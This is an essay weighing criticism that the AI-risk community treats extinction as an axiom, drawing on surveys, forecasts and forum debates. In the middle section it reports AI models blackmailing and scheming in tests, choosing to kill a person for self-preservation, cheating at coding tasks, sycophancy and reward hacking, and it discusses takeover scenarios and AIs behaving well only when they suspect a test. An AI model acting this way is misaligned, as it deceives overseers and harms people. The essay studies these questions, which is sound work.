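# Does the AI-doom community treat extinction as an axiom? Criticism of its social norms, and the evidence

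## Who are the people called AI doomers?

*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) defines "AI doomers" as people who argue that humanity faces a high risk of extinction from artificial intelligence. Most belong to, or took the argument from, three overlapping groups: the rationalists, who formed around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason; effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good; and AI safety researchers. A neutral name for these groups together is the AI-risk community. It is about twenty-five years old and centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Few outsiders paid it much attention until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that more than a hundred million people saw.

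### From a mailing list to the AI companies

Fear of machines that surpass their makers is older than the AI-doom community. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they operated at a higher level.

The institutional history starts in 2000, when Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher of about twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up AI development. He then came to fear that a machine smarter than people might be dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on managing that danger. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2024 MIRI had concluded that human extinction is the default result of further AI development and had turned towards campaigning for an international halt.

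The conversation around the institute moved from one website to the next. The primer *Rationalists* (Futures Garden, 2026) is hostile in tone but describes these moves in useful detail. Yudkowsky launched the SL4 mailing list (short for "Shock Level 4") in 2001 to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In 2006 he began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 he started LessWrong. His essays from those years, "the Sequences", cover probability, evolutionary psychology, quantum mechanics and the risk from AI, so a reader who came for advice on clear thinking also found his case for AI danger there.

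Other institutions formed around the site. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran four-day workshops, at around $3,900 per person, on catching errors in one's own thinking. Futures Garden also describes the workshops as a route into AI-safety jobs. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the ideas to a wider audience through his blogs, Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten.

Effective altruism, by contrast, came from philanthropy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005–2024) shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Part of the movement became longtermist, a term that *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* (Talking Points Memo) traces to the philosopher William MacAskill in 2017. Longtermists reason that far more people could live in the future than live now, so preventing extinction outweighs almost any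 other good deed. Many of them think AI is the most likely cause of extinction. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) says that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, has for years urged talented young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

These groups now overlap, and Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that they form one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study the community through its web forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its research papers, and its prize competitions. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. A few large donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, pay for much of the work.

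### Where the circles part, and what to call them

People in one community, in that sense, can still want opposite things. Goertzel, an AI researcher and a critic of the whole community, separates its mainstream from its harder-line wing. The EA mainstream wants developers to slow down and first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human ones. MIRI and the protest group PauseAI expect that to take so long that they want work on AI to stop indefinitely. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are paid by the companies that MIRI wants to halt. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the "doomer" canon inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. A person can also take advice on charity from EA, or on probability from LessWrong, and have no opinion about AI.

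Some critics draw the boundary much wider. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026), an active member from 2009 to 2019, places the community under "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven ideologies that range from transhumanism to longtermism. Torres argues that the movement really hopes for a universe full of posthuman minds, that every major company racing towards superintelligence came out of the movement, and that even an AI that did exactly what its members want would end the human species. Torres's testimony about beliefs held in that decade is first-hand, but the acronym is less useful for classifying people today because it covers both the companies that build frontier AI and the campaigners who want to ban it.

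The people called AI doomers have never settled on a name for themselves. They first used "AI safety". When groups worried about biased algorithms and misinformation took up that phrase, many switched to "AI alignment", which spread too. Yudkowsky tried "AI notkilleveryoneism", but it did not catch on. "Doomer" came from opponents. Many of the people it describes find it offensive, though some have adopted it for lack of a better name. Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) on the resignation that "the word doom is kind of silly".

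The word "doomer" is also imprecise. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at about one in three, in an essay explaining why he was not as much of a doomer as some people. Most outsiders would call someone with that estimate a doomer.

### The argument in five steps

Versions of the case differ in detail, but the standard one rests on these premises:

1. People will build AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work.
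2. Such an AI will pursue goals, in the sense that it will plan and act to bring about particular outcomes.
3. Those goals will probably differ from human ones, because nobody has a reliable way to instil the right ones.
4. An AI that capable could overpower humanity.
5. By the time people noticed the mismatch, it would be too late to correct it.

Two of Bostrom's ideas support the later steps. The orthogonality thesis, which bears on premise 3, holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an agent pursuing almost any goal hard enough has a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles. Those obstacles could include people and attempts to switch the system off, so the idea bears on premises 4 and 5.

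Each premise has its opponents, and a public exchange in the autumn of 2026 was mostly about the first. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at or just below human level. He also cited a 2022 debate in which Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, which they later did. The evidence on this narrow point has favoured Alexander, and it makes premise 1 much easier to believe than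 it was in 2022. It doesn't support premises 2 to 5, because a machine could surpass people at mathematics and still have no goals of its own, or have harmless ones.

### p(doom) and timelines

Members of the community like to put numbers on their beliefs, and they use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term seems to date from a 2009 comment on LessWrong, and journalists took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

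The overall probability depends on how likely someone thinks each of the five steps is. If they give each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, the probability of all five is about 33%. At 90% a step it is 59%, and at 60% it is 8%. So people who differ only moderately about each step can reach very different results, and a person who treats one doubtful step as certain raises the overall probability without any new evidence.

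Published figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time periods. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave maybe 20% for a single year and included death, enslavement, and collateral damage such as war. "Doom" can also include people using AI to make biological weapons, which doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Someone may therefore report a high p(doom) and still reject about half of the five premises.

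People inside and outside the laboratories also interpret these numbers differently. Axios notes that AI researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To people outside, it sounds like a risk that hardly anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

Timelines, or estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most mental work, are a separate matter. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Alexander among its authors. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) points out that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year at the time, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2026 the group forecast that,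 on the present course, an AI able to do the work of a leading laboratory's researchers will arrive during 2027. Such a system could then improve itself, and its successors could do so faster still. Short timelines do not make the five premises true, but they leave less time to find out whether they are, and they explain much of the urgency in how members talk.

### The Coxon resignation

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they say so more freely in private than to the press.

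Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in public. Axios, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), quoted his most widely repeated words, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more worried.

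Fortune (2026) counted at least five safety-minded exits or mass statements since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for government support for tools to pace development. This departure differed because senior people who still worked at the company backed the leaver's most alarming claim under their own names. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

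Suspicion followed almost at once. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer saw a well-funded campaign for regulation, and noted that donors behind the accounts that spread the thread had also invested in Anthropic. Others thought the companies were advertising the power of their own products. Coxon had denied in the thread that it was a marketing stunt, and he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gained nothing by talking up the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is decent evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

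Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but argues that it predates his laboratory work. He says Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology with some EA funding, and in 2022 received a scholarship from a foundation at the centre of EA giving, though he concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip". If the chronology is correct, Coxon's warning is weaker evidence of what researchers discover inside the laboratories than many readers assumed, because he may have already held the belief when he arrived. The chronology doesn't show whether he had good reasons for it.

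By mid-September, the debate had moved from the resignation to the subculture behind the warning. Duncan (2026) argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that nobody could weigh the warning without understanding that subculture. Talking Points Memo called the popular versions of the subculture's ideas absurd and found the number of doomers who hold them worrying, but insisted that none of this shows AI is safe.

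### Two charges

Critics, including some former insiders, make two complaints that are easily confused. One is that the community treats the extinction premises as settled. These critics say its members argue at length about when the danger will arrive and what to do about it, but seldom about whether it is real. Futures Garden puts its account of the community's beliefs under the heading "The Creed".

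The other criticism is that the community keeps doubters out, so people who might have challenged the premises fall silent, leave, or never join. Futures Garden calls the circle insular and says that leaving it means losing a social world. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the point more mildly. It says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

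## What would it mean to treat extinction as an axiom?

A person who says AI will kill everyone may be repeating a dogma, reporting a conclusion, describing a worst case for planning purposes, or worrying about an unlikely outcome. Critics of the AI-risk community often don't distinguish between these, though only the dogma is plainly a fault.

Critics use "axiom" to mean a premise that a group reasons from and does not leave open to evidence or argument. People who held the extinction premises in this way would accept nothing as evidence against them. They would take a misbehaving chatbot as proof that AI is dangerous, and would even take a well-behaved one as proof that AI can hide its intentions.

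A working assumption can look much like an axiom to an outsider. An engineer designing a fire escape assumes that the building is on fire without believing that it is. Someone testing the safeguards around an AI may likewise assume that the AI is trying to get past them, because the safeguards exist for that case. The assumption makes the work possible and implies nothing about how likely the case is.

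Other people treat the danger as a conclusion. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which leaves little room for doubt. Even a reader who thinks they are badly wrong can accept that they argue for the claim. This kind of confidence depends on reasons, so it should fall when one of them fails.

And some people think extinction unlikely but worry about it anyway. With roughly eight billion people alive, a 2% chance that everyone dies works out at 160 million expected deaths, about twice the toll of the Second World War. Anyone who gives that figure thinks that AI will probably *not* kill everyone, so extinction can't be their axiom. (The 2% might be, if they would never go lower whatever happened.)

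One person can move between these positions in a single day, supposing the worst at work, telling a journalist the risk is 10%, and talking over dinner as if the matter were settled. Critics can therefore easily accuse someone of treating extinction as an axiom, but it is hard to check whether they are right.

### Lakatos and the protected premise

Protecting a premise is sometimes reasonable. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, argued in 1970 that successful scientists do it routinely. He said a research programme has a "hard core" of claims its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of lesser assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Newton's followers kept his laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They worked out where that planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. Astronomers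 tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but the planet they searched for, Vulcan, does not exist, and it took Einstein's theory of gravity to explain the orbit.

Lakatos set limits on this. He called a programme progressive while its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, and degenerating once its members only adjust it to fit surprises after the fact. By that standard, AI safety researchers should be judged by whether holding on to the extinction premises has helped them predict anything, and not faulted simply for holding on to them.

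The comparison is limited because Lakatos was describing how scientists decide what to work on. An astronomer could reasonably have spent years looking for Vulcan while giving it a 30% chance of existing. So although a hard core can justify a research career, it can't by itself justify a high p(doom) or a request that governments halt an industry.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell an axiom from its lookalikes:

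1. Do people state the premise? Nobody can argue with an assumption that never reaches the page.
2. Do they give it a probability below one? This is easy to pass, since a person can say "95%" for twenty years without moving. It also has to apply to each premise separately. Someone may say "20%" only because they doubt that superintelligence will arrive, and never have doubted that it would be lethal.
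3. Can they say what would change their minds, preferably before it happens?
4. Do doubters keep their standing? A group can publish careful probabilities and still punish the people who would lower them.

In a LessWrong thread asking whether the site is simply wrong about AI, one commenter defended having spaces in which people take the basics for granted. People who want to compare two ways of monitoring an AI will not get far if they have to start every conversation by debating whether AI could be dangerous at all.

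That is a working assumption, and the commenter stated it openly. People can adopt it whatever probability they give the claim, because they can take a claim for granted in one discussion and doubt it in the next. But the remaining two tests then depend on there being other places where people debate the basics and properly answer anyone who rejects them. The thread was one such place. If there were few others, newcomers would meet the assumption in nearly every discussion and could easily mistake it for a finding. Relevant evidence includes how readers vote on sceptical posts and what happens to the people who write them.

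### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most developed argument that the community shields its premises from evidence. Their November essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which the three consider the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. They build AI themselves and have money at stake, having founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Barnett says he had been arguing publicly against the community's views since at least 2023, before he planned any company. The essay criticizes a text, so it is only indirect evidence about how members of the community behave.

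Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs trained by anything like present methods will acquire preferences alien to human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Their book compares training to natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet nobody could have foreseen that humans would love ice cream. In the same way, they argue, nobody can foresee what an AI will want after gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal numbers to reduce its errors.

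If that is a claim about existing training methods, Barnett and colleagues argue, existing AIs ought to provide evidence for it. In the chapter that makes the argument, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and practically no research. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for a real hostile superintelligence as proof, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable".

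The book's online appendix does list six kinds of real misbehaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated at coding tasks. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. The essay argues that these behaviours are rare, and that they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives because they are all human vices.

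Yudkowsky and Soares discount the friendly behaviour that most users see from chatbots, because companies train chatbots until they sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that you could explain away anyone's kindness this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but the idea is implausible without some specific sign of it.

The essay also compares training an AI to bringing up a child, because gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, whereas evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it. The book says humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. The essay answers that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, is hard to switch off but still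 can't conquer the world. AIs will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice faults and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

Barnett and colleagues end the essay by calling the book's method closer to theology than to science, because it involves reasoning at length about idealised, all-powerful beings and leads to a conclusion about the end of the world. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily people would get them to behave in a friendly way, and have since explained that their theory was compatible with both. In Lakatos's terms, they are accusing the theory of degeneration, which is the most damaging charge in the essay.

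In January 2026, Vasco Grilo, an EA Forum member who thinks extinction this century is much less than 1% likely, cross-posted the essay by Barnett and colleagues to the forum, where it drew a long argument. Several replies addressed its reasoning. Tristan Katz called the word "alien" a red herring, arguing that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the case for doom needs only goals that differ from what people collectively want. Yarrow Bouchard, who had suggested the cross-post, answered that this is a new argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. Both commenters seem right. The essay undermines the book's claim about alien minds, but it doesn't refute the weaker, standard premise that Katz described.

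The pseudonymous commenter nonn criticized the contrast with evolution. Gradient descent does adjust every connection, but it is directed by a short formula that would fit easily into a strand of DNA. Developers choose their training targets largely by trial and error, so nonn doubts that they have finer control over an AI's motives than evolution had over ours. The criticism is fair, because developers can be able to adjust every part of a system without knowing which adjustment produces honesty. The child-rearing comparison has its own problem, since it assumes a learner that takes in values roughly as a human child does.

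Some LessWrong readers replied to criticism of the single-try argument that practice on weak systems helps but does not remove the problem, because at some point there will be a first AI able to kill everyone, and the lessons have to carry over to it. The two sides disagree about whether failures in the middle range will resemble the fatal kind and whether developers will have time to act on them, and neither has shown that its answer is right.

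The most important reply to the charge of dogma is about evidence. David Manheim accused the essay of counting only one kind. As nonn put it, some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest on logic. When researchers do produce such behaviour in today's models, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Defenders elsewhere on LessWrong add that whether a view is falsifiable depends on which rival view it is compared with. People who expected powerful, goal-directed AI within their lifetimes made a risky prediction compared with those who thought it was centuries away. But people who expect this AI to end in disaster and people who expect it to turn out well make no predictions that the other group would dispute until late in its development.

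Suppose a dangerous kind of AI misbehaves in 2% of tests and a safe kind in 0.2%. One bad result is then ten times as likely from the dangerous kind, while one clean result is almost equally likely from either (98% against 99.8%). So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently take a few scandals seriously and give little weight to an ordinary friendly chat. But a hundred clean results in a row are about six times as likely from the safe kind, if the tests are independent, so anyone who counts the scandals as evidence has to count a long clean record too.

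The one way to discount a clean record is to say that a dangerous AI would behave well whenever it suspected a test, which could be true. But someone who uses this argument to dismiss every clean record, and can't name a test that would get around the problem, is treating the premise as an axiom. Barnett and colleagues are right to press for predictions about weaker systems, and the lack of such predictions counts heavily against near-certainty. It counts much less against a probability of 10%, which requires only that nobody has ruled the danger out.

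People also dispute whether the theory has earned credit for past predictions. Some praise Yudkowsky for foreseeing that AIs would follow the literal wording of an instruction but not its intent. Bouchard replied that engineers had seen this before Yudkowsky wrote about it. In a bicycle simulation from 1998, the programmers rewarded a learning program for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each lap. If Bouchard is right, these failures confirm something the whole field already knew, and add little support to the theory that AI will kill everyone.

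### Would they change their minds?

Much of the thread was about money. Nick Laing found it hard to trust an argument against AI risk from people who run a company that speeds up AI. Bouchard thought the same suspicion could apply equally to the other side, because MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and donors might stop giving if the two said the danger was small. Barnett himself thought it unlikely that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views. He suspects that people's social groups influence their opinions far more than money does.

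Yudkowsky replied that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also pointed out that MIRI had changed its mission twice, first from speeding up AI to making it safe, and later to warning the public. He had announced the first change to the main funder, who was paying for faster AI.

This is evidence that he can abandon a position even when he has something to lose. But both changes were towards greater alarm, so they don't show what good news would make him less alarmed, which is what a critic wants to know.

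Grilo tried to settle the disagreement with a bet of up to $10,000. But nonn pointed out that an ordinary bet on doom is useless to someone who expects it, because the winner will be dead or living in such abundance that the money is worthless. They instead sketched a bet in which Grilo would pay $1,000 immediately, and nonn would pay back double, scaled up by the growth of global share prices, if the world had not been transformed by the end of 2034. They had not agreed on terms when Grilo raised the offer in June 2026. Even this bet would mostly test when powerful AI arrives, and nonn had already said that the disagreement was not about timelines.

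The cross-post was well received, with a score of 108, but in early February Bouchard complained that only one comment so far had engaged with the substance. In the argument about salaries, Jan Kulveit, who thought Bouchard had absurdly undervalued Yudkowsky and Soares's expertise, called the claim "absolutely incredible nonsense" and later questioned whether some people in the discussion were able to think. A moderator ruled, under the essay by Barnett and colleagues, that these comments broke the forum's norms, so in this case the rules protected the sceptic.

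### Waiting for 2028

In mid-2025 a member also asked the community to set its own test. Valentine, who joined the rationalists in 2011 and watched CFAR's early hopes fade from close by, proposed on LessWrong that if the world still felt much the same in 2028 as it did in 2025, everyone should chill out, meaning they should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared the idea to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far.

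Valentine accepted that there was a real concern, but objected to a constant mood of rising emergency in which the emergency never arrives. Valentine's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air by the 1970s and of a population collapse, and later through Y2K and the supposed Mayan apocalypse of 2012. Valentine guessed that many members of the community carry distress from before they could speak and project it onto the world, so that agreeing on how bad things are feels comforting. Valentine also wrote that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into donating or taking up alignment research, and had exhausted many of them.

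The testimony about mood and burnout is first-hand and deserves some weight. The theory about infancy is speculation, as Valentine more or less admitted. A belief held out of fear can still be true, and one commenter objected that the theory explains why people believe something before showing that they are wrong.

The strongest reply was that most people with fairly short timelines expected transformative AI around 2032 to 2037, and hardly any expected something terrible by 2028. About 80% of the forecasts on record would therefore be unaffected if nothing terrible had happened by then. This surprised Valentine, who had heard almost nothing except talk of the next few years.

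Surviving through 2028 would be only weak evidence against a high-risk model of AI. Suppose someone gives 50% to a model that puts a 10% chance on catastrophe by the end of 2028, and 50% to a rival model on which AI is harmless. Out of 1,000 equally likely worlds, the high-risk model is true in 500, and 50 of those end in catastrophe. The other 450 survive, as do all 500 harmless worlds. That makes 950 surviving worlds, and the high-risk model is true in about 47% of them. Three and a half years without catastrophe should therefore lower this person's confidence in the high-risk model by less than three percentage points.

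The result depends on how likely the model said catastrophe was by that date. If it had put the chance at 50%, survival would cut confidence in the model from 50% to 33%. If it had put the chance at 90%, confidence would fall to 9%. The reply to Valentine therefore succeeds for members who really did hold the later dates, but they should apply the same rule to those dates. If their high-risk model puts a 50% chance on catastrophe by 2040, they should lower their confidence accordingly if 2040 passes without one, and they should say now that they will.

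The exchange also showed that what members believe differs from what others hear. The member who cited the later dates agreed that the shortest forecasts get the most publicity, and expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted them. These forecasts are emphasised for a practical reason, since only the short scenarios require immediate action. But a newcomer who hears mainly those scenarios, as Valentine had after fourteen years, will take them for the common view.

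### Forecasts that moved

The AI Futures Project has published dates for its forecasts and tracked their accuracy. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) included many figures that could turn out wrong in their scenario, *AI 2027*, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected the best AI to score 85% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, and it scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast. At that point, Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding fully in 2029, and Lifland in the early 2030s.

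Over the rest of 2026, the forecast dates moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would lay off all its software engineers rather than stop using for coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

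The large jump came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They concluded that the model was wrong, listed possible reasons, and said they couldn't yet tell which was correct. They therefore forecast that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

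The group stated its beliefs as probabilities, published the ways in which they had failed, and revised them in both directions, which people do not do with an axiom. The move to longer timelines is the stronger evidence, because slower progress weakened the case for urgent action that the group wanted to make. The November forecast will also have clearly failed if no such AI exists by the start of 2028 and nobody has slowed development.

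However, the change was to the date. In Lakatos's terms, timelines belong to the protective belt, so a group could revise them every quarter without reconsidering whether a superintelligence would kill people, which is the question critics say members avoid. In their summary, Lifland and colleagues give percentages for the arrival of the most capable systems, but state flatly that companies are not on track to align them. They may well be right, and Hubinger said something similar about his own employer in September. To test that claim as they test their dates, they would have to say which results in alignment research would count as being on track.

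## How much do members disagree about the risk?

Members of the AI-risk community give very different estimates of how likely extinction is, though their answers should be nearly the same if they held it as an axiom. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the published p(doom) figures of well-known people. Among those with ties to the community, the figures range from 10% for Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, through 50% for Holden Karnofsky, who used to run EA's largest grant-maker, to more than 95% for Yudkowsky.

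Part of that spread comes from people answering different questions. The list has 46% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, but that 2023 figure covered any way humanity might irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Christiano gave 22% for an AI takeover. Famous people's estimates are also weak evidence of what ordinary members think, so surveys are better.

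### Inside the community

One of the most recent surveys covers the community's leaders. In February 2026, ahead of a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The question didn't mention AI, so answers could include the risk from nuclear war or an engineered plague.

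The organisers also asked which risks deserved more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. Attendees leaned very slightly towards doing less work on takeover by a misaligned AI, which is the risk the five premises describe. They may only have meant that it already gets plenty of attention, but the result would still be surprising if the group could not question the takeover story.

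The low end of the range is more awkward for the community, because nobody answered below 5%, although plenty of AI researchers do. Jan Kulveit objected that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with one cluster of ideas, which in Kulveit's view accounts for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the guest list leaned that way, but thought the answers still showed a wide range of views. Both points are reasonable. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to attend a summit about it. The community may have driven such people out, or they may never have been interested, and a survey of attendees can't show which.

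The results were similar in a less selective group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which people forecast the year's AI results. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views fairly common in AI safety. Three-quarters of respondents gave a more than 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

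In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed 44 people working on long-term AI risk and published their answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The median estimate was 20% on one question and 30% on a differently worded one. MIRI's staff gave much higher figures than everyone else, as a commenter had predicted. So people in one office can mostly agree even when the community as a whole is divided, and a newcomer who joins that office will not meet the range of views that a survey finds.

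The word "doom" also obscures disagreement about extinction itself. In the discussion of the summit results, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, a fellow safety researcher, who guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that period. Someone whose p(doom) sounds extreme may therefore think humanity will probably survive, though perhaps without being in control.

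None of these totals reveals which premises people doubt. To find that out, someone has to ask for their reasons.

### What safety researchers told an interviewer

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He did the work for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and chose interviewees for their range of opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and their availability. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He approached people at MIRI, but nobody was available, so the sample lacks the community's most pessimistic wing. He also asked interviewees to reason from their own view of the world rather than defer to others, so they may have shown more independence than they usually do.

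Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the scenario in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two rejected it. The other eight may not have taken a side, since McLean didn't cover every topic in every interview.

Alex Turner, one of the two, works on AI safety and directly disputed premise 3. He argued that the story assumed AIs would be "literal genies" that misread every request. A chatbot asked for a short program usually works out what the user meant. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person ordered it.

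Others accepted that AI could ruin the future but described a different catastrophe. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that the owners of AI would make extreme inequality permanent, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and shops once unreliable AIs ran them, and that the economy would collapse. Daniel Filan imagined AIs gradually taking over the economy and leaving humans a reserve about the size of Australia.

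One answer did resemble an axiom. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, said she would assume that AI could cause problems unless she knew why it couldn't, and that this was unacceptable. That is a defensible rule for licensing a dangerous product, since regulators ask drug companies to show that a medicine is safe. But it isn't a way to estimate risk, because only a guarantee of safety would change the conclusion.

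Several people also complained that asking for a probability was unhelpful. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean summed up their attitude as "The important thing is that it's not zero!" This is a little worrying, because someone who believes it has no reason to notice when the evidence moves a risk from 30% to 3%, and that difference should matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to give up to prevent it.

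Nine interviewees thought the movement had relied too much on theoretical arguments, chiefly those in the Sequences and in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eight called it too insular, and four thought its members did not think for themselves enough. Turner complained of "hero worship". Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realising it.

Most of those eight were complaining about something other than the exclusion of doubters. Two regretted the community's bad relations with researchers on AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two thought it undervalued other disciplines, and two disliked its jargon. Elmore came closest to saying that the community keeps doubters out. She recalled hearing members complain that too many stupid newcomers were arriving, and she guessed that this was because the rationalists had *wanted* to work only with people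 who saw things their way.

McLean had expected less disagreement and concluded that the field is more divided than an outsider would infer. A year later, Valentine was similarly surprised by the disagreement about timelines.

### Twenty-two sceptics in effective altruism

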